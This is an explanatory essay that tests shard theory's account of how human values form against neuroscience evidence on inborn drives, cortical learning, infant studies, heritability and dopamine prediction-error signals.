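# Testing shard theory's account of value formation against the neuroscience of reinforcement learning

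## What shard theory says about how values form

Shard theory is an account of how people form values, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set out in September 2022 in *The shard theory of human values*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong. They argue that people are not born with most of what they later care about. Genes build a small, fairly crude system that reacts to simple events such as sugar on the tongue. Each time that system fires, the brain strengthens the thoughts and actions that came just before. After years of this, a person has many separate influences on their decisions, each tied to the kind of situation in which it formed. Pope and Turner call a cluster of such influences a shard.

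Both men came to the subject from AI alignment, the attempt to build AI systems that pursue what people want them to. Pope was then a doctoral student in computer science at Oregon State University and Turner a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, according to *The heritability of human values* (2022), a critique from behaviour genetics. Their post belongs to *Shard Theory* (2022), a series of twelve essays by Pope, Turner and colleagues. In a later interview with Daniel Filan, host of the alignment podcast AXRP, Pope gave two reasons for studying people. The first is that anyone who wants a machine to respect human values needs some idea of what those values are and how they arise. He also thinks that the best way to give a machine such values is to copy the process that produces them in humans. He compares this to having a second painter reproduce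 a painting by working as the first one did. A photograph would capture every visible detail but miss the texture of the brushwork, whereas the second painter would partly reproduce even features that nobody thought to list. The strength of this argument depends on how accurately the human process is described, and that description is a set of claims about the brain.

Four parts of the brain matter most for judging those claims:

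- The cortex is the folded outer sheet of the brain, on which perception, language and planning depend.
- The striatum lies beneath the cortex, receives signals from nearly all of it and helps to select which action goes ahead.
- Midbrain dopamine neurons are a small population of cells that release the chemical dopamine into the striatum and parts of the cortex, and many neuroscientists regard their firing as a teaching signal.
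- The hypothalamus, at the base of the brain, monitors bodily needs such as food, water and salt and helps to drive the behaviour that meets them.

Shard theorists usually divide the brain more simply. *Shard Theory: An Overview*, written by a member of Team Shard during a training programme for alignment researchers, puts the inborn reward circuits in the subcortex (everything below the cortex) and the learner in the neocortex (most of the human cortex). This division is too coarse in at least one place, because the striatum is subcortical but is also one of the main sites where reward changes the connections between neurons.

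### Three assumptions about the brain

Pope and Turner begin by assuming that the cortex learns from scratch. Genes fix its large-scale layout, but the local wiring at birth is close to random, so a newborn has no circuit for juice or for friends. In *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome*, another essay in the series, Turner concludes that genes cannot build a circuit that detects the thought of death and attaches fear to it, because an adult's concept of death sits at no predictable place in the brain. Pope qualified the assumption when Filan asked him about it. He said that genes specify some regions more closely than others, and that the prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning, arrives with little behaviour built in. Newborns do have reflexes, and their eyes follow faces more than other things, but Pope claims only that the inborn structure of the cortex carries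 little information about how to behave.

In shard theory, the brain also does self-supervised learning. It predicts what it is about to sense and adjusts itself to reduce the error, without needing a teacher or a reward. Pope describes the brain making many such predictions at once and on different timescales, some about what the eyes will see in the next second and others about the state of the body. This learning produces a world model, a representation of objects, events and the consequences of actions. *Shard Theory: An Overview* argues that any capable learner needs something like self-supervised learning because rewards are too infrequent to train a complicated system by themselves.

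The remaining assumption is that the brain does reinforcement learning, which means it learns from the rewards that follow its own activity. "Reward" here means the signal from inborn circuits that starts the strengthening, not the feeling of pleasure or the juice. Pope and Turner suppose that these circuits respond to simple sensory facts. A reinforcement event is an occasion on which reward changes the brain so that what led to the reward becomes more likely in similar situations.

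Filan asked whether these processes were enough to explain learning within a lifetime. Pope answered that they explain most of it, and he named some other factors: an infant's tendency to look at faces, the distances between brain regions, and the amount of noise in neurons. He treats these mainly as factors that bias learning in one direction or another.

Pope's evidence for the assumptions is mostly indirect. He refers listeners to a series of fifteen posts by Steven Byrnes, who researches brain-like AI, and then to similarities between the brain and deep learning, the training of artificial neural networks with many layers. For example, when a person and a language model process the same text, a simple linear formula can predict much of the person's recorded brain activity from the activity inside the model. This is some evidence that the cortex and the model represent language in similar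 ways, and it fits the idea that both learn by prediction, but it has no bearing on whether reward builds values. Pope also points out that blind people have much the same morals as sighted people, even though their sensory experience is very different and the human brain probably didn't evolve to compensate for that difference. He infers that a simple learning process arrives at human values quite reliably. But if genes specified values in detail, we would also expect blind and sighted people to agree, so the observation does little to separate the two views.

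### The juice pouch

In the founding post, Pope and Turner explain the mechanism with a story about a baby and a pouch of juice. They offer the story as speculation about how one simple value could form.

In shard theory's account, a baby's value for juice starts to form when some juice accidentally gets into its mouth. The sugar triggers an inborn circuit, which produces a reward. The baby has no concept of juice yet, and the circuit doesn't depend on one because it responds to sugar on the tongue.

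The next step is credit assignment, the process that determines which earlier thoughts, actions or connections a reward strengthens. Suppose the baby saw a pouch in front of it and reached out just before the sweet taste. The reward strengthens the connection between that sight and that movement, so the baby is more likely to reach out the next time a pouch appears in the same position. At this stage the baby has little more than a reflex, "if there is a pouch in front of me, grab it", which is useless when the pouch is off to one side.

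*Shard Theory: An Overview* gives the same account using a lollipop and adds how reflexes become linked. A baby's random crying may lead someone to bring the lollipop close enough for the sight of a red disc to trigger the learned reach. The reward that follows strengthens both the crying and the reaching, so behaviour that leads to sugar only indirectly can still be reinforced.

Meanwhile, the baby's world model has been developing through prediction. The baby comes to represent a pouch it cannot currently see, such as one behind it or in the next room, and this representation can now trigger behaviour just as the sight of the pouch did. Turning round when there is a pouch behind it leads to juice, so reward strengthens turning round in that situation. *Shard Theory: Is It True for Humans?*, a later review of the theory, identifies the same progression, from grabbing at the pouch to moving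 about in search of it and then to modelling where it might be. The early rules need not disappear as new ones accumulate, and all of them have led to juice in the past.

Planning changes how these influences work. Once the child's world model can predict future events, the child can imagine walking to the kitchen and finding a juice pouch there. The circuits that respond to juice also respond to imagined juice, which makes the child more likely to adopt the plan. Pope and Turner say that the shard "bids" for the plan. Bidding is a metaphor for how several learned influences can act on the same imagined plan, some for it and some against, with their combined effect determining whether the child carries it out. If the trip does end in juice, the reward strengthens the influences that favoured going.

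Pope and Turner say that the child now values juice, not reward. The influences take their input from the world model, and a small child's world model contains juice but nothing that represents the activity of its own reward circuits. The reward has strengthened a tendency to steer towards the pouch. In the interview with Filan, Pope calls reward the chisel that shapes the values, not the thing valued. Whether people might still come to want reward for itself once they know about it is a separate dispute.

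*The Shard Theory of Human Values*, CHAI's one-paragraph notice of the post, uses a friend's smile as its example. The smile activates the reward system, credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that led to it (deciding to meet, telling a joke), and a "friendship-shard" forms that inclines the person towards the friend's company when the friend is near. These are the same steps as in the juice story, but the first is harder because a circuit that responds to a smile has to find a face in a visual scene and tell one expression from another, while taste receptors detect sugar directly. If genes cannot build such a circuit, friendship needs some other source of reward.

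### What counts as a value, and what counts as a shard

Pope and Turner define a value as any contextual influence on decision-making. By this definition, care for a friend is a value, and so is a hungry person's desire for a donut they walk past. Pope and Turner know that hardly anybody would list donuts among their values, but they include both because they think the two work the same way in the brain. The definition makes it easy to overlook that this is a hypothesis. An experiment on people's desire for snacks tests the theory's account of values in this broad sense, but it may reveal little about honesty or anything else a person would defend in an argument.

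Speaking with Filan, Pope described values in more ordinary terms. He said that values affect which plans come to mind. For example, someone who thinks about getting their mother out of a burning building imagines firefighters carrying her to safety, not an explosion that throws her body clear. Values also affect how people rank the plans they think of. Filan objected that what comes to mind depends just as much on what a person has done before or finds easy, and asked what makes some of these tendencies values. Pope answered that it is largely endorsement. People encourage some tendencies in one another and want to keep some in themselves. They want to remain good people, for instance, but do not much mind whether they stay better at one programming language than another. This is a sensible answer, but the definition of a value as a contextual influence does not mention endorsement, so the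 theory still needs to explain how people come to endorse a few of their influences and disown others.

A shard is a set of learned, context-triggered influences on decisions that grew from similar past reinforcement events. The juice-shard therefore includes the early grabbing reflex, the later turning and searching, and the support for plans that end in the kitchen. The triggering context can also be internal. Pope suggests that a person could have a shard that activates when they notice themselves thinking rudely and pushes their next thought in a kinder direction.

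Context-dependence is meant to explain some oddities of self-control. Filan brought up people who keep Oreos out of the house because they know they would eat them. Pope replied that an agent with a fixed trade-off between biscuits and fitness would have no reason to do this, since it would weigh them the same way whether or not the biscuits were in view. But if seeing an Oreo activates influences that are otherwise inactive, a person making plans with no Oreo in sight has good reason to keep Oreos out of the house. This explanation is plausible, but economists and psychologists have others, such as a tendency to overvalue immediate rewards, so the example illustrates the theory more than it supports it.

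Shards act on a shared planning process. Pope and Turner think that most shards don't have their own world model or do their own planning, as a full subagent would. They put the typical shard at about the level of a thermostat or a bacterium in how it pursues goals. The founding post warns against taking talk of bidding to mean that shards are a committee of little people in the head.

*Shard Theory: An Overview* is much less restrained. It begins with simple circuits but holds that large shards can become intelligent enough to negotiate and even scheme against one another. Its example is a student who dislikes their own egotism and turns down the best law school that accepts them, because life there would reward and strengthen the egotism. The overview treats this as a coalition of shards keeping a rival weak. But the example can be described more simply as one person foreseeing a change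 in their own character and preferring to avoid it, which doesn't require the shards themselves to foresee anything. Pope was more cautious about such questions of structure. Asked whether a single shard can both suggest plans and judge them, he declined to answer, saying that no evidence favoured one way of dividing things up over another. But the size of a shard matters for testing the theory, because a unit that can be anything from a reflex to a negotiator will fit a very wide range of behaviour.

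### What the founding post leaves open

Pope and Turner do not specify the brain's learning algorithm. They write that the brain somehow reinforces the thoughts that led to reward, and that the basic rule is probably crude. *Shard Theory: An Overview* offers one candidate, which is to strengthen every computation that was active during the last thirty seconds but not just before then. This rule would also strengthen irrelevant actions, such as fidgeting, that happened to precede reward. According to the overview, a fidget does not gain strength steadily because it precedes reward only by chance, though it may survive as a tic, while anything that regularly helps bring about reward gains strength over many occasions.

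The overview acknowledges that shard theory has trouble explaining how adults get better at working out which of their past actions were mistakes, sometimes long after the event and without any new reward or punishment. If credit assignment is a primitive subcortical process with no access to what a person understands, greater wisdom should not improve it. The overview suggests that shards may influence which memories the prediction system trains on, but calls the matter "underexplained". It also says that the theory probably won't work out in the end.

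Pope and Turner also acknowledge that the founding post leaves out cultural learning and moral reflection, and that it does not work out the role of learned reinforcers, which are events that come to act as rewards because they have regularly come before one. In the interview, Pope gives the example of a dog whose trainer makes a sound before each treat until the sound itself works as a reward. These omissions are large gaps for a theory of human values. Juice is an easy case, because sugar sets off an inborn circuit and the child comes to value the thing that contained the sugar. No sensory receptor detects justice. Children learn about fairness, or the demands of a religion, largely from other people's words and example, and they later revise these ideas by thinking. Evidence that the juice story is right would not show how far it extends to values of that kind.

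### The claims that evidence can test

Without the baby and the pouch, the theory comes down to five claims on which studies of animals and people can bear.

1. Inborn reward is simple. The circuits that genes build respond to crude signals, such as sugar on the tongue, and do not detect learned concepts such as friendship or death.
2. Reward strengthens what preceded it. This holds for thoughts and plans as well as for movements, and whatever gains strength becomes more likely in similar situations.
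3. The resulting influences are strongest in contexts like those of past reinforcement. A pouch on the table should pull harder than a pouch that someone mentions in a setting where the child has never had juice.
4. Different influences compete through a planner. They act together on the plans that a person imagines, and their combined effect settles which plan the person adopts.
5. The influences attach to things in the world, such as juice or a friend, rather than to the reward that built them.

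## What the genome can build into the reward system

Shard theory's claim that inborn reward is simple rests on Turner's argument, in *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome*, that learned concepts have no predictable location in the brain. Suppose natural selection favoured people who found the thought of helping a friend rewarding. To produce that reward, genes would have to build a circuit that fires only when a person has this thought, and the circuit would need input from the neurons that represent friends and helping. But children learn these concepts, so genes have no fixed location to connect the circuit to.

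Receptors on the tongue and output cells in the retina occupy predictable positions, so genes can connect them to reward. Turner therefore doesn't object to the idea of an inborn detector for cute faces, provided it takes its input from the retina. But he denies that genes can build detectors for thoughts about one's family, for cheating on a partner or for someone else's higher status. If he is right, values that involve such concepts have to develop from cruder signals.

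Turner first gave genes less than a 4% chance of having such access, raised this to about 8% after a conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, and lowered it to 3% in August 2022. He lowered it partly because of a 1950s dispute about pecking in chicks. The zoologist Konrad Lorenz had called the behaviour innate, and his critic Daniel Lehrman pointed to evidence that it develops from movements the chick makes inside the egg. That evidence is a good reason to study development before calling a behaviour inborn. But pecking involves no abstract concept, so the example seems to be weak evidence against such access.

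### Learning and steering

Steven Byrnes, whose posts Pope cites as evidence, proposes dividing the brain into parts that learn from scratch and parts that do not. In *"Learning from scratch" in the brain*, last revised in January 2026, he defines a part as learning from scratch if its output is at first no more useful to the animal than chance, and becomes useful only through learning within the animal's lifetime. An empty memory stick and an artificial neural network with random initial connection strengths both fit this description. Byrnes puts more than 90% of the human brain by volume in this category, which he calls the Learning Subsystem. It is mainly the cortex, the striatum and the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps to coordinate movement. The rest is the Steering Subsystem, mostly the hypothalamus and the brainstem, the stalk that joins the brain to the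 spinal cord. It works from birth, runs many reflexes by itself and sends reward signals to the Learning Subsystem.

Byrnes thinks genes specify the learning rules, the large-scale wiring and how fast each region learns, so he does not regard the newborn brain as a blank slate. Learning can even produce behaviour that most people would call instinctive. He imagines a bird whose brainstem can detect whether a song sounds right but contains no instructions for singing it. The bird would learn its species' song by trial and error.

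The next post in the series, *Two subsystems*, uses this division to explain why the brain processes sights, tastes and smells twice. The visual cortex learns whatever patterns occur in what an animal sees, so genes cannot specify which of its cells will respond to a hawk. The superior colliculus, a visual structure in the brainstem, can have fixed wiring. For a mouse, a dark shape expanding in the upper part of its view often means a diving bird, and Byrnes reports that a brainstem circuit for detecting such shapes connects directly to another that makes the mouse run. If the inaccessibility argument is right, inborn reactions to sights and sounds should depend on detectors outside the cortex, which can be tested.

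### Whether the cortex starts out random

Evidence from newborns is consistent with Byrnes's map. He cites Morton and Johnson, who concluded in a 1991 review that structures below the cortex control most newborn behaviour, and Blumberg and Adolph, who argue in a 2023 paper that the cortex has no control over movements of the eyes, face, head and limbs at birth and gains it slowly over the first year and beyond. This shows that newborn behaviour doesn't require an organised cortex, but the cortex could still have inborn structure that comes into use later.

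Byrnes also argues from the number of connections. The adult cerebellum contains about 50 billion granule cells, tiny neurons that mix incoming signals in many combinations. The human genome holds less than a gigabyte of information, so genes probably don't specify every connection these cells make. In fruit flies, the corresponding cells are wired differently even in genetically identical individuals. If the mixing is random, any cells that receive the mixture have to learn what it means. The argument is strong for the cerebellum but weaker for the cortex, where Byrnes finds similar cells in many but not all areas. He also says he is unsure whether the wiring is random in vertebrates.

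Byrnes's main reason for believing this is that he has spent years using the assumption to explain facts about the brain and has not hit a dead end. Other people can't easily check that. He names the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker among those who would probably reject his view, since they hold that evolution has equipped the mind with many specialised modules. He also says that few neuroscientists have asked which parts of the brain learn from scratch, so there is no settled opinion.

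Newer evidence comes from atlases that sort the cells of the mouse brain by which genes are active in them. In *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, a review that has not yet been peer reviewed, Chen and Macosko (2026) report that the learning regions (cortex, striatum and cerebellum) contain a very large number of neurons but repeat largely the same types. The steering regions (hypothalamus and brainstem) have far fewer neurons and many more types. Chen and Macosko fit a power law in which the number of cell types grows as *N*^α, where *N* is the number of neurons. The exponent α is below 1 in the learning regions, so doubling the neurons adds relatively few types, and above 1 in the steering regions, where doubling the neurons more than doubles the types.

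We would expect this if evolution enlarged a general-purpose learner by copying its parts and built inborn drives one at a time. Chen and Macosko thank Byrnes for inspiring this interpretation, so it is not independent of him, though the atlases are. The cell-type evidence is also inconclusive, because two patches of cortex made of the same cell types could still have different inborn connections.

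### Whether concepts have an address

Turner's argument could fail even if the cortex learns everything, because, as he notes, learning might put the same concept in roughly the same place in each brain. A sighted child's visual cortex learns to pick out edges, then shapes, then people, and each stage might settle in a predictable position relative to the one before. Genes could then build a circuit that checks the place where the concept of a person usually forms. Turner replies that people born blind develop very different functional areas. The circuit would check the wrong place in their brains, yet they care about others as much as anyone does.

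Brain imaging gives this reply only partial support. In people born blind, much of the visual cortex takes on other work, including hearing and language. But some areas that respond most to one category, such as faces or tools, appear in roughly their usual positions when blind participants touch objects or hear about them. Inherited large-scale wiring is a likely reason. Byrnes's definition of learning from scratch allows for such wiring, but it still means that genes influence where the brain stores broad kinds of knowledge. However, a patch of cortex that responds most to faces contains a great many neurons, and its position is little help in finding which of them represent a particular friend. Turner's premise is too strong for faces in general, but it remains plausible for friendship, debt or death.

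### Ways around the missing address

An inborn circuit might also pick out a concept by what accompanies it instead of by where it sits. The clearest case is imprinting, in which a newly hatched chick follows a large moving thing that stays nearby, normally its mother. A commenter under *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* calls the general method proxy matching. A crude inborn circuit responds to the moving thing while the learning parts of the brain build a detailed representation of it. That representation then takes over, and the chick follows only its own parent. During the early period, chicks will also imprint on a human or a glider, which suggests that the inborn part is crude. The commenter extends the idea to sexual attraction, jealousy and empathy, but offers much less evidence for these.

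Pope answered that he and Turner both accept imprinting. Turner considers it consistent with the argument because a chick's senses detect a large moving object directly. He said he struggles to think of a similar stand-in for a concept such as being cheated. The stand-in would have to accompany cheating reliably enough to explain why people care so much about punishing cheats.

Another critic thinks the body provides the link between the genome and learned concepts. Animals were regulating hunger, reproduction and their responses to danger long before they had a large cortex, and the cortex learns to predict the bodily states that result. When someone thinks about a dangerous-looking person with a weapon, older circuits start a fear response, and the thinker feels it. The learned concept becomes connected to the inborn fear response even though no gene specifies where the concept is in the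 brain. Turner conceded that his essay should have discussed this, but asked what evidence there was that it gives genes access to abstract concepts.

Despite their different language, both sides now think that genes act through rough signals that usually accompany the right thing. They may still disagree about what those signals do. Another commenter pointed out that imprinting could work in two ways. The inborn detector might trigger reward, which would then build a habit of staying close to the parent. Or the detector might teach the brain which learned concept stands for the parent, and decisions would then depend on that concept without reward having to build the attachment. The commenter suspects that both happen. Shard theory needs reward to be the main mechanism, and the inaccessibility argument gives no reason to expect that it is.

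### Inborn detectors and drives

Human newborns seem to have at least a few detectors more elaborate than a taste for sugar. Byrnes cites Morton and Johnson for evidence that a brainstem mechanism draws newborns' attention to faces, and he thinks something similar exists for speech sounds. The face detector would give an infant plenty of practice with the most important objects around it. But shard theory's example of the friendship-shard seems to require that smiles be rewarding from birth, and a tendency to look at faces does not show that. Studies of newborns are also easy to misread. Two respected books report that newborns copy adults who stick out their tongues, but Byrnes notes that infants also stick out their tongues at flashing lights and bursts of music.

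Research on the hypothalamus and brainstem is more direct, because experimenters can switch on particular cells. Chen and Macosko list groups of cells in rodents whose stimulation produces thirst, the urge to breathe, itch, nausea or something like the experience of social isolation. Other hypothalamic cells drive mice to care for pups. Some of these circuits also change with experience. Byrnes describes one in the mouse hypothalamus, reported by Stagkourakis and colleagues in 2020, that makes an animal more aggressive the more fights it wins. He regards it as a simple counter with one or a few adjustable settings, whereas the cortex may have billions.

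Chen and Macosko go further and count loneliness, embarrassment, compassion and curiosity among the inborn drives. Their most striking evidence comes from case reports in which electrical stimulation of the midbrain or hypothalamus made patients feel despair or shame, or made them extremely generous. These cases show that a signal from deep in the brain can set off a complicated emotion, but not that the stimulated cells represent what shame is about, since the patients were adults and the current could act on a lifetime of learning.

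This long list is still hard to reconcile with a small and fairly crude reward system. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes a similar proposal from 2016, in which evolution supplies many highly specific cost functions (measures of error or success) that train different parts of the cortex. Turner calls inborn circuits simple, but he explains in a footnote that he only means simple relative to a hard-coded detector for high status, much as the code for a machine-learning experiment is simple compared with the network it trains. A brain with hundreds of specialised drives could still be simple in this sense.

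### Whether infants prefer helpers

If values have to be learned, a young baby should have no preferences that an adult would recognise as moral. The best-known evidence against this is a 2007 study by Kiley Hamlin and colleagues. Infants watched one character help a climber up a hill and another push it back down, and most then reached for the helper. Hamlin and Karen Wynn reported a similar result in 2011 using puppets and a toy in a box, with 75% of nine-month-olds choosing the helper.

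Other laboratories have struggled to repeat these findings. *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers* (Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues, 2015) reports two attempts at the box study, with different experimenters each time, and neither reproduced the preference. *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?* (Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone, 2020) describes a repeat of the 2007 study that used animated videos and drew on detailed advice from Hamlin. Half of the infants, 16 of 32, reached for the helper.

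The largest test came from ManyBabies, a consortium of more than 800 researchers that repeats infant studies in many laboratories at once. ManyBabies chose the hill study because it was the most widely cited demonstration of social evaluation in infants and earlier attempts to repeat it had given mixed results. The consortium's paper, *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, reports evidence against the preference in this set-up. It concludes that the effect is weaker than earlier studies estimated, develops later, or does not exist.

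*Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* did find the preference, measuring where infants looked instead of what they reached for. It also used a scene with a ball, for which the effect may be larger. A reach is a single forced choice, so it may be a noisier measure than looking. *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, a review of the consortium's first decade, likewise argues that larger samples cannot overcome some limits of current methods.

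The failed replications remove a prominent objection to shard theory, but they do not show that babies have no values. A successful replication would not have refuted the theory either. Byrnes calculates that even a three-month-old has had about four million waking seconds to learn. An eleven-month-old who prefers helpers may have learned from experience that helpful people are good to be near.

### What heritability shows

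Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, makes a different objection in *The heritability of human values*. Heritability is the share of the differences between people in a population that goes with differences in their genes. Researchers often estimate it by comparing identical twins, who have nearly all their genes in common, with fraternal twins, who share about half of the genes that vary between people. In the simplest version,

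heritability = 2 × (*r* for identical twins − *r* for fraternal twins),

where *r* is the correlation between twins on some trait. If identical twins correlated at 0.5 on a measure of conservatism and fraternal twins at 0.3, heritability would be 0.4. Growing up in the same family would account for another 0.1, and the remaining half would reflect experiences that the twins did not share, along with errors of measurement. The formula assumes that families treat identical twins no more alike than fraternal twins in ways that affect the trait.

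Miller cites a 2015 meta-analysis that covered 17,804 traits and more than 14 million pairs of twins. Average heritability was 0.49, and the shared family environment typically made little difference. He puts the heritability of political values at about 40% and lists studies that found genetic influence on religiosity, moral intuitions, food preferences and attitudes to dishonesty. He thinks these findings contradict a theory in which everyone inherits the same few reward circuits and learns the rest.

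Turner replies that genes can affect a value without encoding it. His example is mathematical skill, which is heritable even though our ancestors were hardly selected for it and genes probably contain no mathematics. Genes could make the relevant brain regions learn faster, or change the random connections that neurons start with. The same could be true of political views. A person who inherits a stronger response to threat may find different policies attractive without an inborn concept of a policy.

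Heritability estimates can't be used to choose between these explanations, because they measure how much genes contribute to differences between people, not how a trait develops. If everybody inherited an identical circuit for recognising friends, its heritability would be zero because people would not differ in it. A value that each person learned from scratch could still be highly heritable if people differed genetically in how strongly they responded to sugar, danger or company. Genes also affect what people experience. A child who is sociable partly for genetic reasons attracts more company, and what the child learns from it counts as a genetic effect in a twin study.

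Miller also notes that the heritability of behavioural traits tends to rise with age, whereas he takes shard theory to imply that genes have most of their effect before birth. But a commenter on his essay points out that inborn reward changes as people mature, most obviously when sex drive increases at puberty. The small effect of the shared family environment is harder for shard theory to explain, because one might expect children raised under the same rules and rewards to end up with similar values. Pope and Turner could answer that siblings have different friends and reinforcement histories even in the same house. That may be true, but they would need to show which of those differences matter.

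Miller also argues that Turner's reasoning would prove too much. Genes build a heart or a spine without first scanning a finished one, so he sees no reason why they could not build a complex value. This misses Turner's point, because a heart develops in a predictable place through a process that genes guide throughout, whereas Turner is asking how genes could connect a circuit to a concept that does not exist until a person learns it. Miller's comparison would work if the concept were inborn, so the dispute again depends on how much of the cortex learns from scratch.

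### Which version of the claim survives

The evidence suggests that genes supply more than a simple reward circuit with a handful of triggers. The hypothalamus and brainstem contain many specialised drives, some of them social, which people inherit in somewhat different forms. Inborn concepts also cannot yet be ruled out. Nobody has shown that the newborn cortex lacks useful structure, and a face detector already does part of what a concept does.

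The evidence best supports the view that genes build many detectors and drives, and perhaps a few rough categories such as faces, but no dedicated circuits for most of the concepts in adult values. This gives shard theory a sufficient starting point, but researchers still need to identify which inborn signals provide the first rewards for friendship or fairness.

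## Dopamine as a teaching signal

Shard theory also needs a mechanism by which reward changes the brain. Pope and Turner leave this open. Many neuroscientists think that midbrain dopamine neurons signal the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it had predicted, and that this difference, the reward prediction error, drives learning. If they are right, a reward strengthens what came before it only when the reward is better than expected.

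### The temporal-difference rule

The proposal uses a rule from computer science called temporal-difference (TD) learning. A learner that follows this rule gives every situation a value *V*, which is an estimate of how much reward will follow. This is a narrower meaning of "value" than shard theory's. As the learner moves from one situation to the next, it calculates an error:

δ = *r* + γ*V*(next) − *V*(now)

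Here *r* is the reward it receives during the move, and *V*(now) and *V*(next) are its estimates for the situation it is leaving and the one it is entering. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The learner then corrects its estimate for the situation it has just left:

*V*(now) ← *V*(now) + αδ

The learning rate α sets how much of the error it corrects at once.

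Suppose each drink of juice gives the baby a reward of 1 and α is 0.5. The first pouch has a value of 0, because the baby has no reason to expect anything from it. The baby then gets juice and nothing else, so the error is 1, which raises the pouch's value to 0.5. At the second pouch, the baby predicts half of the reward, so the error is only 0.5.

| Pouch | Value before | Error | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|
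| First | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Second | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Third | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.875 |

After the tenth pouch the value is about 0.999. The juice is as sweet as it was at the start, but it now produces almost no error, so the value barely changes. If the fourth pouch had been empty, the error would have been −0.875, and the pouch's value would have dropped to about 0.44.

The same rule explains how something that is not rewarding in itself can come to act as a reward. Suppose that after the third pouch, the baby starts to hear the fridge door open just before a pouch appears. The door has no value yet, and the baby gets no juice when the pouch appears, but the pouch has a value of 0.875. With γ at 0.9, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 0.875 − 0, or about 0.79, and the door gains a value of about 0.39 before the baby drinks. The pouch has become a learned reinforcer, like the dog trainer's sound in Pope's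 example. Its value still depends on the juice, so if the juice stopped coming, the pouch would lose its value, and then the door would too.

### Recordings from animals

The best-known evidence comes from recordings in monkeys that Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague published in 1997. The Transmitter's *Reconstructing dopamine’s link to reward* outlines the work. A light came on, and the monkey then received a bit of apple or juice. At first the dopamine neurons did not respond to the light and fired more when the reward arrived. After training, they fired in response to the light instead of the reward. If the light came on and no reward followed, their firing dipped.

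These changes in firing are small and quick. *The dopamine circuit as a reward-taxis navigation system* reports that the neurons normally fire about four or five times a second, and *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity* reports that a burst lasts one or two hundred milliseconds. The TD rule predicts all three of Schultz's findings. Its error is large when juice is a surprise, moves to the earliest event that predicts juice, and turns negative when the juice fails to come. According to *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, 55 to 80% of recorded neurons behaved this way. *Updating dopamine reward signals* reports that in a later task with several steps, monkeys' dopamine responses also tracked the size of the error as the rewards still to come changed from step to step.

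A burst at the light could also mean that dopamine signals how good the animal's prospects are, and so represents value rather than error. In The Transmitter's *Does a new theory of dopamine replace the classic model?*, Harvard neuroscientist Naoshige Uchida describes a 2020 experiment meant to distinguish the two. His group had mice travel along a virtual corridor towards a reward, and sometimes teleported them forwards or backwards. If dopamine represented value, a jump forwards should have raised it to a new level and kept it there. An error signal should change only briefly, when *V*(next) suddenly differs from *V*(now). Dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, the lower front part of the striatum, rose briefly after forward jumps and fell briefly after backward ones.

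Some dopamine neurons respond to movement or threats rather than reward. The Transmitter reports that in songbirds learning a song, dopamine signals errors in the bird's own performance. This suggests that the output of an inborn song detector, like the one Byrnes imagined, could reach the dopamine system. In another experiment, when a potential mate answered a male's song, his dopamine neurons stopped responding to water and responded to her call. These results are encouraging for shard theory because they suggest that a social event or an internal standard can drive the same kind of signal as food. But they also mean that the signal from a given reward depends on what else is happening.

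### Blocking, and how dopamine reverses it

Recordings can't show that dopamine causes learning. The best way to test that is to find a situation in which reward arrives but animals fail to learn, and then supply the missing dopamine. Psychologists have known of such a situation since the 1960s. *Reward and value coding by dopamine neurons in non-human primates* explains that animals learn about a cue only if reward follows it closely and is unexpected, so they fail to learn when they already expect the reward.

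In *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning*, Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues (2013) began by demonstrating this in rats. They taught the rats to put their noses into a port during a 30-second sound to get sugar water. Next they paired a light with the familiar sound for one group, which already expected sugar, and with a new sound for the other. Both groups got sugar after the light. When the experimenters later presented the light alone, the rats that had already expected sugar spent less time at the port, because the familiar sound had blocked learning about the light.

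The TD rule explains blocking if the predicted reward is the sum of the values of the cues that appear together. Suppose the sound already has a value of 1 and the light has a value of 0. Their combined prediction is 1, the reward is 1, and the error is 0, so the light gains no value however many times sugar follows the pair.

Steinberg and colleagues then repeated the blocking procedure with artificial bursts of dopamine. They used optogenetics, in which researchers give chosen neurons a light-sensitive protein so that a laser can make them fire. They activated the rats' dopamine neurons with one second of laser pulses as the rats received sugar they already expected. One control group got the same laser light but lacked the protein, and another had the protein but received the stimulation between trials.

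On the first test with the light alone, the rats whose dopamine burst had coincided with the sugar responded more than either control group. Averaged over three tests, the difference was only a trend (*p* = 0.055). Responding may have faded because no sugar followed the light during testing. But in the first experiment, blocking was clear over three tests but not on the first alone, so the two results don't match neatly. Steinberg and colleagues also checked whether the stimulation simply made the sugar better. When they stimulated rats drinking one of two equally liked flavours, the rats did not come to prefer that flavour.

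In a further experiment, plain water replaced the sugar. Control rats soon lost interest in the cue, as expected after repeated negative prediction errors. Rats that received dopamine stimulation with the water kept responding much more than controls, and they were still quicker to go to the port the next day, without any stimulation.

Other experiments support a causal role for dopamine. *Optogenetic Mimicry of the Transient Activation of Dopamine Neurons by Natural Reward* (Kim, Baratta and colleagues, 2012) found that dopamine bursts about as short as those that follow a natural reward were enough to reinforce what mice did. *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity* reports that adding dopamine stimulation to juice made monkeys prefer the associated picture within 20 to 25 repetitions. *Optogenetic blockade of dopamine transients prevents learning induced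 by changes in reward* (Chang, Gardner and colleagues, 2017) found that suppressing the bursts stopped rats from learning about extra reward. Suppressing them also stopped the rats from learning about a change of flavour that made the reward no better, which suggests that some dopamine signals do not carry value.

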